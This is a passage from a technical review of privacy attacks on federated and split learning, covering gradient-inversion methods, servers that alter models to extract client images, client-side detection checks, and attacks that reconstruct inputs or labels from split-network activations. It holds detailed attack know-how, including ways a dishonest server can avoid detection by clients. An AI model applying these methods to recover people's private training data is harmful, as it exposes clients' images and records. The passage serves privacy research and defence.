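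Guo and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error that grows with the square root of the number of pixels in the batch. Doubling the width and height of every image doubles the limit, as does using four times as many images. The proof assumes that *f* is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. But they attribute the poor results on deeper networks to the many false low points of *f*, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

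Some attacks use a generator to restrict the search to realistic images, as attacks on finished models do. Their results can look excellent without revealing much about the client. GGL, an attack from 2022, searches for a latent code whose image produces a gradient matching the client's. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise and kept only the label, GGL still produced a convincing picture of the right class. Zhu and colleagues found that GGL produced clearer pictures when clients had more data, which should have made the attack harder, and nothing useful when the generator was untrained. Oksuz and colleagues proposed a measure of leakage that subtracts what an attacker could achieve without the signal. By that measure, these pictures leak mostly the label.

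Two other kinds of generator attack came closer to the original pixels, but both had strong requirements. One worked only on networks with the sigmoid activation function, which few modern networks use. The other involved training a network to turn gradients into images, which required auxiliary data similar to the client's.

### Several local steps

Most of these tests give the server a single gradient, as in FedSGD. Guo and colleagues also tested FedAvg, with the client making one to five passes over its data before it sends an update. When the server knew the client's step size, batch size and number of passes, it could simulate the local training during the search. Its best PSNR on CIFAR-100 was then 15.17, which still corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 17%. The best PSNR fell to 13.67 when the server simulated the training with the wrong settings, and to 11.62 when it treated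 the whole update as one gradient. Guo and colleagues concluded that several local steps protect clients without any further defence.

Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with nine attacks in a simulated federation. They began with conditions that favoured the attacker: 100 clients, batches of 10 images and one local pass, which is about 40 steps per round on CIFAR-10. DLG produced disordered images. Inverting Gradients produced some vaguely recognisable images, but when each client had ten times as much data it produced only patches of colour. It also failed when the batch size rose to 50 or the number of passes to five. Zhu and colleagues judged the images by eye instead of scoring them, but the failures they describe are clear.

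Zhu and colleagues did recover clear images in one test. They divided the data among 1,000 clients, about 50 images each, and used DLF, an attack designed for several local steps, on a network with a single hidden layer. They consider this setup unrealistic because such a simple network reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for ResNet-18. But some clients do have only 50 records, and fully connected networks are common for tabular data.

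Newer attacks are much better at inverting updates from several training steps. An update sums the gradients along the path the client's parameters take during local training, but the server has only the two ends of that path. SME (2023) picks a point on the straight line between them and adjusts the guessed images until their gradient there has the same direction as the update. NL-SME (2025) replaces the line with a curve and adjusts its shape during the search. PI-SME, introduced in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026), uses the same kind of curve but averages the gradient over seven points.

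Averaging helps because there may be no single point on the path whose gradient has the same direction as the sum. Ghosh and Bhattacharya checked this using the real images and the client's real path. After 100 steps, the gradient at the best single point had a mismatch of 0.024 with the direction of the sum, where 0 is a perfect match. Averaging the gradients at two points on a fitted curve reduced the mismatch to 0.008. The table gives their PSNR scores for reconstructed CIFAR-100 images.

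| Attack | After 100 local steps | After 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients (2020) | 15.01 | 12.28 |
| SME (2023) | 21.88 | 18.26 |
| NL-SME (2025) | 25.77 | 20.29 |
| PI-SME (2026) | 26.52 | 23.20 |

After 100 steps, Inverting Gradients scores almost the same as the best score Guo and colleagues got from it with several local steps. This suggests that their result reflected the limits of a 2020 attack more than the protection FedAvg gives. With PI-SME, the typical pixel error after 100 steps is about 5%.

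Ghosh and Bhattacharya's test conditions still favoured the attacker. Their networks had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the images were no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. The client took its 100 steps by going through the same five batches 20 times, whereas the 40 steps in Zhu and colleagues' simulation each used a different batch. The number of images used to compute an update may therefore matter more than the number of steps. If so, clients with few records would be the most exposed. The new attack also performed worse when the batch contained fewer classes, although it declined more slowly than SME and NL-SME. None of this has yet been shown for deep networks or large photographs.

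### Low-rank updates to vision transformers

Clients that adapt a large pretrained model often train only a small part of it. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the client keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of narrow matrices, whose products it adds to those weights. The update is then much smaller, so it might reveal less. Guo and colleagues attacked vision transformers trained this way and reconstructed small images fairly well but large photographs poorly.

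A vision transformer cuts each picture into patches and adds to each one a positional embedding, a set of numbers that marks its position. LoRA normally leaves these numbers fixed, so the update contains no gradient for them. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026) found that the search then often returns the patches in the wrong order, because a wrong arrangement gives almost the same gradient as the right one. The paper's attack has the server specify an architecture with trainable positional embeddings in every layer, and also uses a pretrained image generator.

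The change raised the PSNR of a generator-based attack from 15.77 to 25.91 for single CIFAR-10 images and one local step, and from 11.71 to 19.54 for faces of 128 × 128 pixels. The gain on CIFAR-10 was just as big when the added matrices had a rank of only 16, so it did not depend on a large update.

When clients had 16 images each and took two to eight local steps, the attack did much worse than on single images, both by PSNR and by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Its PSNR was only 13.1 to 13.6, slightly below the 14.0 to 14.1 of an older attack that used neither the generator nor the extra embeddings, but its LPIPS was better than the older attack's.

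Badiya and colleagues call their server honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture before training and then follows the protocol. But the server chose that architecture to make the images easier to recover. The extra embeddings add a little computation and, according to the paper, improve the model's performance, so a client would have an innocent explanation for them. A client that checked for later changes to the model would find none.

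### A client that trains a generator

Clients can also attack one another, although they receive only averaged parameters. In an attack designed by Hitaj and colleagues (2017), a dishonest client picks a class held by others and trains a generator to imitate it. The client uses the shared model as the discriminator, the network that classifies pictures as real or fake, and adds an output for fakes. In each round, the client trains the generator to produce pictures that the latest shared model assigns to the chosen class. The other clients keep training the shared model on real examples, which makes it a better discriminator and so improves the generator.

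Zhu and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten digits with ten clients, each making two local passes in batches of 50. The generator produced recognisable 3s after three rounds. The digits were worse with 100 clients but still legible. The attack failed on CIFAR-10, although Zhu and colleagues had not tuned its settings for those images.

They also point out that clients are not normally allowed to add an output to the shared model. Like most attacks on finished models, this one recovers what a class looks like, so a legible image of a 3 does not show that the client learned anything about a particular person's data.

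### Servers that add layers

A dishonest server can avoid the difficulties of gradient matching by changing the model before sending it out. Robbing the Fed (Fowl and colleagues, 2022) inserts a fully connected layer in front of the normal network, so that dividing weight gradients by bias gradients can recover the raw images. A second added layer restores the original image size for the rest of the network.

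Every unit in the inserted layer measures the same property, such as brightness, but has a different cut-off. If only one image falls between the cut-offs of two neighbouring units, subtracting one unit's gradients from the other's isolates that image, as in the later attack on tables by Diana and colleagues. The server sets the cut-offs so that each interval, or bin, is equally likely to contain an image, so it must know roughly how brightness varies in the clients' data.

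With 1,000 equally likely bins and a batch of 64, about 60 images should each be alone in a bin. Guo and colleagues recovered 60 of 64 images from CIFAR-10, 60 from CIFAR-100 and 61 from ImageNet, and resolution and training made no difference. Zhu and colleagues used only 100 bins, and in their tests this attack was the only server attack that kept working with larger batches, more data per client and five local passes.

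The inserted layers are hard to hide because they are so large. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, 1,000 bins require about 150 million weights in the first inserted layer alone, while all of ResNet-18 has about 12 million. The layers can also ruin the training that the attack exploits, as when ResNet-18 with the inserted block failed to converge in tests by Zhu and colleagues. When they put a simpler convolutional network behind the block, the attack failed, probably because the gradients grew out of control during local training.

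LOKI (2024) adds a convolutional layer in front of the inserted block and gives each client different filters. The filters send each client's images to a different place in the next layer, so the gradients stay separate even in a sum over many clients.

### Servers that alter weights

Other attacks keep the architecture and change only the parameters. The "trap weights" of Boenisch and colleagues make the positive weights of each first-layer unit slightly smaller in magnitude than the negative ones. Most inputs then give a negative sum, and the unit fires only on the few that match its pattern. If the network begins with convolutional layers, the server can first set their filters to pass images through unchanged. *ARES* (2026) explains that the images then reach the network's own fully connected layer.

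Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also designed a version of their attack in which a dishonest server changes mainly the first layer's biases. The server sets them so that about half the units activate for two examples in the batch, a sixth for three, and a few for only one, which lets the subtraction start and continue. With one auxiliary batch to help set the biases, this version recovered every record in batches of 512 from the motion-sensor data, far more than the version that alters nothing.

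"Fishing" (Wen and colleagues, 2022) changes the last layer instead. It makes the network much less confident about one class, so that an example of that class dominates the batch's gradient. The server then runs gradient matching as if the batch contained a single image. Guo and colleagues found that batch size no longer mattered, though image resolution and network depth still did. The attack also worked better on trained networks than on untrained ones, the opposite of ordinary gradient matching.

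*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the most that such attacks can extract in one round. SEER, the last attack in the table, trains the altered weights instead of setting them by hand.

| Attack | What the server changes | Examples recovered | Works after several local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbing the Fed | Adds layers | 256 of 256 | Yes |
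| LOKI | Adds layers, with different filters for each client | 436 of 512 | Yes |
| Trap weights | First-layer weights | 50 of 100 | No |
| Fishing | Last-layer weights | 1 of 256 | Disputed |
| SEER | Weights throughout the network | 1 of 512 | No |

Gong and colleagues list the fishing attack as ineffective under FedAvg, but Guo and colleagues write that its performance does not drop there because only one example contributes to the update.

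### Whether clients would notice

The usual objection to all these attacks is that clients can inspect the model they receive. Bouros and Liavas cite this as a drawback of attacks by a dishonest server, which they leave out of their study. Wang and Li (2025) make the fullest case for this objection in *Hear No Evil* and conclude that such attacks are not a serious threat to practical systems.

Added layers are the easiest to detect. If the client has its own definition of the network and the server's file contains parameters for an unknown layer, standard software either reports an error or ignores those parameters. This does not help if the server also supplies the architecture, as Badiya and colleagues assume.

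A client can check for altered weights by comparing each filter's largest entry with the sum of the others, because a filter that passes the image through has one large entry and the rest near zero. Another check divides the largest gradient from a single example in the batch by the sum of the others, and a ratio above 1 is considered suspicious. Wang and Li found that the fishing attack raised this ratio from 0.03 to infinity. The check missed Robbing the Fed, because that attack extracts many images at once and no single gradient dominates. However, the weights that Robbing the Fed inserted were conspicuous because they were the same for every bin.

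SEER (Garov and colleagues, 2024) is harder to detect because the model's weights come from ordinary optimisation and show no obvious pattern. The server uses auxiliary data to train the weights together with a secret decoder, until the decoder can extract one image from a client's gradient, such as the darkest in the batch. The attack isolated a single image more than 90% of the time, even in batches of 512.

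Wang and Li argue that this success depends on batch normalisation. If a server without it divides images into as many equally likely brightness bins as there are images in the batch, a given bin has only about a 37% chance of holding exactly one image. Batch normalisation makes each image's activations depend on the rest of the batch, so the network can respond to the darkest image, of which there is always exactly one. Many newer networks normalise each example separately, which removes this advantage. Local training also overwrites the altered weights, and SEER was already much weaker after five rounds of single-step training. These are good reasons to expect SEER to fail in many systems, but networks with batch normalisation remain in use, including ResNet-18, on which Wang and Li tested their own detector.

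That detector looks for abnormal parameters and activations rather than for any particular attack. Before normal training, the client takes five training steps on 128 of its own examples. After each step, it records the average, spread and largest value of the parameters in the layers that attackers usually alter, and of the activations after batch normalisation. It then measures how many standard deviations each new value is from the earlier ones. This deviation stayed below 4,000 throughout the training of an untampered ResNet-18, but fishing raised it to nearly 100 billion after a single step.

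The detector took less than a second, but on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, not on a phone. The main results cover only fishing, which the simpler gradient check also catches, so they do not show that the detector would catch SEER. The detector must also run in software that the client controls, because a dishonest server operator who also writes the client's app could leave it out.

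### A closed-form attack with nothing to detect

Guo and colleagues concluded that closed-form attacks, which calculate the data instead of searching for it, perform well but are easy for clients to detect. They reached this conclusion partly because they included only attacks by a malicious server in the category. SPEAR and the passive 2026 attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover exact examples without changing the model, so a client could not detect them by inspecting it.

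The two results apply under different conditions. The 2026 attack requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer and ReLU. Guo and colleagues tested closed-form attacks on ResNet-18, which begins with a convolution, so the server had to insert a layer or alter weights to extract anything. The 2026 tests also used random initial weights and a single FedSGD step.

Inspecting the model is therefore useful for clients that train convolutional image networks. It does not protect a hospital that trains a fully connected network on patient records and sends single gradients. Taking several local training steps before sending an update would prevent the 2026 attack in its present form, but not SPEAR, which usually still succeeds when clients have few records.

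## Experiments on split networks with an honest server

In plain split learning, the server never receives the gradient of the client's parameters, so it cannot use gradient matching. If it follows the protocol, it has to reconstruct the client's inputs from the activations at the cut. Its success depends largely on what it knows about the client's part of the network. Some researchers give the attacker the weights of that part, some allow only queries to it, and others allow neither.

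### Weights, queries or neither

In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (2019), He, Zhang and Lee attacked trained networks that a client device and a server run together, so the client part no longer changes. Erdoğan and colleagues summarise the three cases tested: the attacker has the weights of the client part, can submit inputs and read the activations, or has neither kind of access but knows something about the data. He, Zhang and Lee recovered inputs in all three cases, with varying accuracy.

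The small network from the first section shows how these cases differ. Its client part turned a patient's two measurements into activations of 0.5 and 0.3. An attacker with the weights can write two equations for the unknown measurements *a* and *b*:

0.5*a* + 0.25*b* = 0.5  and  *a* − 0.5*b* + 0.1 = 0.3

The solution is 0.6 and 0.8, which are the patient's measurements. When the client's part of the network has many layers, the attacker cannot solve the equations directly, but can adjust a guessed input until it produces the observed activations.

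An attacker who can only submit inputs can work out the weights first. The inputs (1, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1) produce the activations (0.5, 1.1), (1, 2.1) and (0.75, 0.6). Raising the first measurement by one adds 0.5 and 1 to the activations, and raising the second by one adds 0.25 and −0.5. These changes are the weights. For a deep network, an attacker would usually skip this step and train a decoder on many pairs of inputs and activations.

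An attacker who has neither the client part's weights nor the ability to query it must build a substitute for it and invert that. Erdoğan and colleagues consider this case the closest to split learning, where the server normally has neither. They add that attacks without the weights depend heavily on how much the server knows about the original task.

Some split systems do let the server make queries. *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry* (2026) studies vertically partitioned data, where each client holds different facts about the same people. In this setting, an honest-but-curious server can train a copy of a client's layers on the activations its queries return.

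### Inverting modern networks with queries

Queries are very useful against modern image networks. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, describe an attack called FIA-Flow that needs only 4,096 images and their activations, about 0.3% of the ImageNet training set. It reconstructs a picture in three steps:

1. A network translates the activations into the compressed code of a ready-made image autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress pictures and restore them.
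2. A second network, adapted from the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, corrects the code so that it resembles the code of a natural photograph.
3. The autoencoder's decoder turns the code into a picture.

The attacker trains the first two networks once and can then invert any new message without a search. With ResNet-50 cut at an early layer, reconstructions of 1,000 new photographs had a PSNR of 30.01 dB, a typical pixel error of about 3%.

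With a cut near the end of ResNet-50, the PSNR was only 20.31, and the correction in the second step did not raise it. But that step raised the share of reconstructions that a classifier labelled correctly from 4% to 37%. The correction seems to add plausible detail that fits the activations without bringing the pixels closer to the original.

The 37% may be too high, because the classifier was itself a ResNet-50, and Ho and colleagues found that a similar classifier can accept reconstructions that people would not recognise. Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, describe each original and its reconstruction, then compare the descriptions. The main object was the same in both descriptions for 18% of the images. Splitting the correction into ten smaller steps raised this share to 38%, although the PSNR fell by about one decibel.

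Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DIA*, also used a diffusion model, the same type of generator as Stable Diffusion, to carry out their attack. They found vision transformers especially vulnerable. Their attack raised the PSNR over earlier attacks by an average of 54% on vision transformers and 17% on ResNets. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the final layer of one vision transformer still allowed accurate reconstruction.

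### Guessing the input and the weights together

UnSplit, the attack by Erdoğan and colleagues, assumes that the server knows the architecture of the client part but has no auxiliary data and cannot make queries. The server starts with a random image and random weights for the client part. It adjusts the image to bring the output of this guessed client part closer to the observed activations, then holds the image fixed and adjusts the weights, and repeats. A penalty on total variation discourages noisy images.

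The attack is difficult mainly because many combinations of weights and inputs produce the same activations, as in the earlier example with the message (4, 3). The attack can therefore match the activations perfectly and still return the wrong image.

Erdoğan and colleagues concluded from their tests that split learning without encryption provides "no more than a false sense of security". With a cut after the first layer, a network using their copy of the client part classified 97% of handwritten digits correctly, against 98% for the original network. The reconstructions were less convincing, with a mean squared error of 0.056 on CIFAR-10 before the client part had trained.

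On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so an attacker who ignored the activations and always guessed a uniform grey image would have a mean squared error of about 0.06 and a PSNR of about 12. If Erdoğan and colleagues used the same scale, UnSplit's score was hardly better than this.

UnSplit did worse in later tests on larger networks. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* that it almost failed even with a cut after the first layer, where its PSNR on CIFAR-10 was 11.03, slightly below that of the grey image. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, got no recognisable images from UnSplit at any of their four cuts. The attack was also slow, taking between 70 minutes and nearly two hours for a single batch on half of a high-end graphics processor.

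### Training a substitute on similar images

The more successful attacks use auxiliary data instead of knowledge of the architecture. The server trains a substitute for the client part on its own images, then trains a decoder to invert the substitute. Because the server has both the images and the substitute's activations, it can produce any number of training pairs for the decoder. It then applies the decoder to the real client's activations.

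A decoder trained on a substitute for the client's part of the network works on the real one only if both represent images in the same way. Two networks can do the same task equally well with different activations. Xu and colleagues trained three networks to detect smiles, using the same settings but different random initializations, and found that they focused on different parts of the same face. A decoder trained on one of these networks would reconstruct images incorrectly from the others' activations.

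PCAT, an attack by Gao and Zhang (2023), aligns the substitute with the client part by training it to work with the server part. FORA, the attack by Xu and colleagues, ignores the server part and compares activations directly. While split learning is under way, the server adjusts the substitute in two ways:

- It trains a discriminator to distinguish the substitute's activations from the client's, and adjusts the substitute to fool it.
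- It reduces a statistical distance between the two collections of activations, so that they also match on average after several transformations.

The server keeps the activations that the client sends in the last pass over its data. When training ends, the server trains the decoder and applies it to those activations. The server needs no labels, and its substitute for the client part can have a different architecture.

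Xu and colleagues tested the three attacks on CIFAR-10 with MobileNet, an image network, and on CelebA faces with ResNet-18. They took their auxiliary data from other collections, using 5,000 images from CINIC-10 and 10,000 faces from FFHQ. The table gives the PSNR for cuts from shallow to deep.

| Cut | CIFAR-10: UnSplit | CIFAR-10: PCAT | CIFAR-10: FORA | CelebA: UnSplit | CelebA: PCAT | CelebA: FORA |
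|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 11.03 | 22.10 | 25.87 | 9.26 | 13.45 | 17.72 |
| Layer 2 | 10.48 | 17.29 | 22.19 | 8.70 | 12.05 | 17.11 |
| Layer 3 | 11.14 | 13.18 | 18.93 | 10.66 | 11.63 | 14.19 |
| Layer 4 | 8.62 | 11.08 | 10.45 | 7.94 | 10.60 | 13.00 |

At the shallowest cut, FORA's typical pixel error on CIFAR-10 was about 5%. At the deepest cut, all three attacks scored below the uniform grey image. The PCAT scores come from researchers proposing a rival attack, but they let PCAT train on 5% of the private CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the private faces, an advantage FORA did not have.

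The source of the auxiliary data made a large difference for faces. When Xu and colleagues replaced the FFHQ photographs with other images from CelebA, FORA's PSNR at the second cut rose from 17.11 to 21.55. On CIFAR-10, a similar change raised it only from 22.19 to 22.78. One possible reason is that face collections crop and align pictures differently, which affects every image in a collection the same way.

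The server does not need auxiliary examples of everything in the private data. When the auxiliary images showed only living things, FORA could still reconstruct aeroplanes and cars, and the average PSNR on CIFAR-10 fell by less than four decibels, to 18.43. Cutting the auxiliary set to a fifth of its size reduced the quality only slightly. For CIFAR-10, that left 1,000 images, which a split-learning server could easily collect.

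### A substitute, a decoder and two discriminators

Zhu, Luo and colleagues use both the server part and the client's activations to align the substitute. They call their attack SDAR, short for simulator decoding with adversarial regularization. When a batch arrives from the client, the server first does its normal work, updating its own part and returning the correct gradient. It then does the following:

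1. It runs a batch of auxiliary images through the substitute and the server part. It holds the server part fixed and adjusts the substitute so that the predictions match the images' labels.
2. It trains a discriminator to distinguish the substitute's activations from the client's, and adjusts the substitute to fool it.
3. It trains a decoder to turn the substitute's activations back into the auxiliary images.
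4. It runs the decoder on the client's activations. A second discriminator learns to distinguish the resulting pictures from real auxiliary images, and the server adjusts the decoder to fool that one too.

The pictures in the fourth step are the reconstructions. In plain split learning, the server has the labels and also feeds them to the decoder and both discriminators.

The first step works because the client and server parts are trained together, so the server part can use only activations arranged in a certain way. In the small network, the server's two weights are 0.6 and 1. Suppose a substitute computed the right activations for the patient but in reverse order, 0.3 and 0.5. The prediction would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.68 instead of 0.6. Over many patients, such errors would raise the loss, and training would push the substitute towards the client's arrangement. Zhu, Luo and colleagues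 argue that the server part also memorises something about the private images, and that the substitute learns this by training against the server part.

But matching predictions do not guarantee matching activations. In the example, activations of 0.6 and 0.24 also give a prediction of 0.6, so a substitute could produce them for this patient instead of 0.5 and 0.3. Its decoder would then learn the wrong mapping from activations to inputs. The first discriminator can detect such differences if they make the substitute's activations as a whole look unlike the client's.

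With the deepest of the four main cuts, removing SDAR's first discriminator weakened the attack far more than removing the second discriminator or the labels. The full attack had a mean squared error of 0.0212 on CIFAR-10. Without the first discriminator, the error was 0.0579, about the same as for a uniform grey image. Removing the second discriminator raised it only to 0.0234, and withholding the labels from the decoder and discriminators raised it to 0.0229.

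Zhu, Luo and colleagues chose networks they expected to be hard to invert. ResNet-20 and PlainNet-20 each have 20 layers, grouped mostly into nine blocks, but only ResNet-20 has residual connections. The client ran between four and seven blocks. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, SDAR's error rose from 0.0084 at the shallowest cut to 0.0212 at the deepest, while PCAT's rose from 0.0237 to 0.0568. Training the substitute without knowing the client's architecture made little difference to SDAR, whose error at the deepest cut was then 0.0258. Its reconstructions there looked only slightly worse than those from an attack in which the server alters the returned gradients.

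The auxiliary data in these tests were unusually good. The researchers split each collection in half, giving one half to the client and the other, with labels, to the server. When they gave the server only a twentieth as many images as the client, the error rose to 0.0297. On CIFAR-100, removing ten of the 100 classes from the auxiliary data raised the error from 0.0220 to 0.0329. SDAR cannot use auxiliary images from classes that the private data lack, and the tests did not include auxiliary images from a different collection. The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that using a different collection could matter a great deal for faces.

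Clients with different kinds of data also make the attack harder. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the error rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0419 when ten clients held 20 classes each. Zhu, Luo and colleagues still considered the images acceptable. They suggest that a server could use a separate auxiliary set for each client, because it knows which client sent each batch.

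### Depth and width of the cut

Li and colleagues recommended a deeper cut because they expected the activations there to contain less redundant information. The experiments mostly support this, but a deeper cut often also changes the number of activations, so the table separates the effects of depth and number of activations. The third column gives the number of activations, calculated from each network's standard dimensions, divided by the number of values in the image. The last column gives the typical pixel error.

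| Attack and network | Where the client part ends | Activations per image value | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR on ResNet-20 | Block 4 of 9 | 2.7 | 9% |
| SDAR on ResNet-20 | Block 5 | 2.7 | 11% |
| SDAR on ResNet-20 | Block 6 | 2.7 | 12% |
| SDAR on ResNet-20 | Block 7 | 1.3 | 15% |
| FIA-Flow on ResNet-50 | Stage 1 of 4 | 5.3 | 3% |
| FIA-Flow on ResNet-50 | Stage 2 | 2.7 | 3% |
| FIA-Flow on ResNet-50 | Stage 3 | 1.3 | 5% |
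| FIA-Flow on ResNet-50 | Stage 4 | 0.7 | 10% |

Errors for the two networks are not comparable because the attacks, images and conditions differ. Within ResNet-20, the error rises between blocks 4 and 6 although the number of activations stays the same, so depth has some effect apart from the number of activations.

In ResNet-50, moving the cut from the first stage to the second gave almost no extra protection. Reconstruction quality dropped most sharply at the last stage, the only one with fewer activations than the image has values. Judged by GPT-4o-mini's descriptions, 70% of reconstructions showed the same main object as the original for the first two stages, 63% for the third, and 18% for the last. A developer who moved the cut from the first stage to the third would give the client much more work and still expose the main object in most of the pictures.

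Reconstruction quality does not depend only on the number of activations. DINOv2-B, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images, outputs about 1.3 activations per image value even in its last block. Yet FIA-Flow's typical error there was 10%, the same as for the last stage of ResNet-50. The reconstructions from DINOv2-B did show the right main object more often than those from ResNet-50, for 30% of the images.

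Zhu, Luo and colleagues tested width more directly by doubling or halving the number of filters in each layer while keeping the cut at block 7. SDAR did better on the wider networks and worse on the narrower ones. Although a wider network is a more complicated function to invert, a wider cut also gives the attacker more numbers about each image. Zhu, Luo and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had often used unusually wide client parts with shallow cuts, which made their attacks look stronger than they would be on standard networks. For example, Gao and Zhang tested PCAT on a network with up to 512 filters in a layer, compared with at most 64 in the standard ResNet-20, and gave the client at most four convolutional layers.

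Residual connections also seem to help the attacker, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' argument about invertible layers. At block 7 on CIFAR-10, SDAR's error was 0.0212 on ResNet-20 and 0.0350 on PlainNet-20, which has no residual connections.

A deep cut can defeat a particular attack, as it did for FORA on MobileNet, but it makes the client do more of the computation. With the cut at block 7, the client already holds 46% of ResNet-20's parameters, and one more block would give it more than the server. Zhu, Luo and colleagues also tried having the client run all nine blocks, which left the server with only 650 parameters. Even then, SDAR's error was still falling after 40,000 batches. But the client was still sending more numbers than the image contains, because the server did the averaging step that reduces 4,096 activations to 64. Moving that step to the client would take little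 extra computation and make the message much smaller, but it would leave the server with only the final classification.

### Labels that the client keeps

In U-shaped split learning, the client keeps its labels but sends the server a gradient that depends on them. Erdoğan and colleagues showed how a server can recover the labels from that gradient.

The attack by Erdoğan and colleagues assumes that the client holds only the output layer and sends a gradient for one example at a time. The server creates a copy of the output layer with random weights, computes the gradient that the copy would produce for each possible label, and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the client's. They report perfect accuracy.

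Random weights are good enough because the label largely determines the signs of the gradients. In the earlier example with three classes, the bias gradients were 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the second class was correct. Suppose the copy gives the classes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The table shows the bias gradients it would produce for each label.

| Label tried | Bias gradients from the copy | Squared distance from the client's |
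|---|---|---|
| First class | −0.7, 0.4, 0.3 | 3.44 |
| Second class | 0.3, −0.6, 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Third class | 0.3, 0.4, −0.7 | 2.24 |

The second label is clearly the best match, even though the copy's probabilities are wrong. For the weights, each of these entries is multiplied by the activations entering the output layer, which the server has because it computed them.

The perfect score depends on favourable conditions. A gradient averaged over a batch mixes the labels of many examples, and a client that keeps several layers is harder to copy. In the attack as Erdoğan and colleagues define it, the server also compares gradients of the output layer's weights. The server needs only the gradient with respect to that layer's inputs to continue backpropagation. That gradient combines the entries for all the classes using weights the server does not have. A client that sent only that gradient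 would reveal the label less directly, although with a single output its sign can still be enough, as in the small network.

SDAR recovers labels without using the client's gradient in this way. In the U-shaped version, the server trains a second substitute, this one for the client's final layers. It then runs the client's activations through its own part of the network and this substitute, and takes the prediction as the label. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a client batch size of 128, about 98% of the labels were correct at all four cuts. The image reconstructions were about as good as in plain split learning. PCAT's label accuracy fell to random guessing at the deepest cut.

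The second substitute easily overfits the auxiliary data. To prevent this, the server replaces some of the auxiliary labels with random ones during training, with a probability of 20% in this test. Without these replacements, label accuracy sometimes fell almost to zero, and the reconstructions got worse.

Zhu, Luo and colleagues take the high accuracy as evidence that the server part contains information about the private images. Part of that accuracy may also have a simpler explanation. The client's first layers and the server part have both trained on these images, so the activations leaving the server part probably cluster by class. The server then only has to match clusters to classes, which it can do using its own labelled images. If so, keeping just the last layer or two gives the client's labels very little protection against a server with labelled images of the same kind.

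### Which reasons for cutting still hold

Keeping the client's weights from the server, which was part of the case for splitting the network, offers images real protection only when the server also lacks similar data. UnSplit, which uses no auxiliary data, failed on standard networks, while FORA and SDAR, which do use it, succeeded at many cuts without the client's weights or architecture. Zhu, Luo and colleagues consider it an open question whether a server could succeed with neither knowledge of the client part nor similar data. But a server operator usually knows what the network is for and can often find a few thousand similar images.

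No message contains the full set of parameters, which still prevents some attacks. The closed-form attacks on federated learning calculate exact images from the first layers' gradients, so a server without those gradients cannot carry them out. None of the attacks on activations in this section recovered exact images, and SDAR's typical error was 9% or more.

A split-learning server, however, can attack far more images, because a large batch does not obscure individual images as it can in a federated update. Once the decoder works, the server can apply it to the activations the client sends for every image. SDAR's reconstructions also improved as training continued, because the server kept receiving activations to train the substitute on.

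Few of these results allow a direct comparison with federated learning, because the researchers used different networks, images and attackers. *USPLIT-VQA* (2026) comes closest. It applies the same two attacks to centralised training, federated learning and U-shaped split learning of a network that answers questions about pictures.

| Attack and measure | Centralised | Federated | U-shaped split |
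|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder: mean squared error | 0.0018 | 0.0013 | 0.0175 |
| Decoder: PSNR | 27.42 | 28.80 | 17.56 |
| Decoder: SSIM | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.796 |
| Deep Leakage from Gradients: PSNR | 6.08 | 6.00 | 5.70 |

The decoder was much less accurate on the split network, with a typical pixel error of 13%, compared with 4% for federated learning. But this kind of decoder normally inverts activations, which federated clients do not send, so the result may reflect differences between the trained networks more than what each server could recover. An SSIM of 0.796 also means that much of the picture's structure is preserved.

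The gradient attack failed in all three settings, with typical errors of about 50%, so the small differences in its scores mean little. It dates from 2019, and a newer attack, published by Ghosh and Bhattacharya in 2026, can reconstruct small images after 100 local steps. A fairer comparison would use an attack of that strength against the federated clients and an attack like SDAR against the split clients, with the same images, auxiliary data and network.

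## Experiments on split networks with a dishonest party

A dishonest server can change the activations that the client's part of the network produces, whereas an honest-but-curious server has to work with them as they are. The dishonest server can do this because the client updates its layers using a gradient that the server sends and the client cannot check.

In the small network from the first section, the client sent activations of 0.5 and 0.3, and the server returned gradients of −0.48 and −0.8. Both gradients are negative, so the client's next step raises both activations. If the server returned 0.48 and −0.8 instead, the client would lower the first activation and raise the second. Without the server's weights, the client cannot tell which gradients are genuine. Over many batches, a server can use forged gradients to train the client's part of the network for a task the server chooses.

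Tampering is easier to notice in federated learning than in split learning, because each federated client receives the whole model. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021) point out in *SplitGuard* that a federated client can measure the model's accuracy on its own data. Federated attacks that add layers or alter weights also leave traces in the model, which the client can inspect. A split-learning client needs the server's help to measure accuracy, and a dishonest server can train a separate network honestly and use that one for the test. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) counts the lack of robust ways to verify training among split learning's main limitations.

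### The feature-space hijacking attack

Pasquini and colleagues used this control to build the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA). The server needs unlabelled auxiliary data, but it does not need to know the client part's architecture or weights, or even the task that the clients want to learn. In FSHA, the server builds a network that it can invert and makes the client part imitate it, whereas FORA, one of the attacks by an honest server, trains a substitute to imitate the client part.

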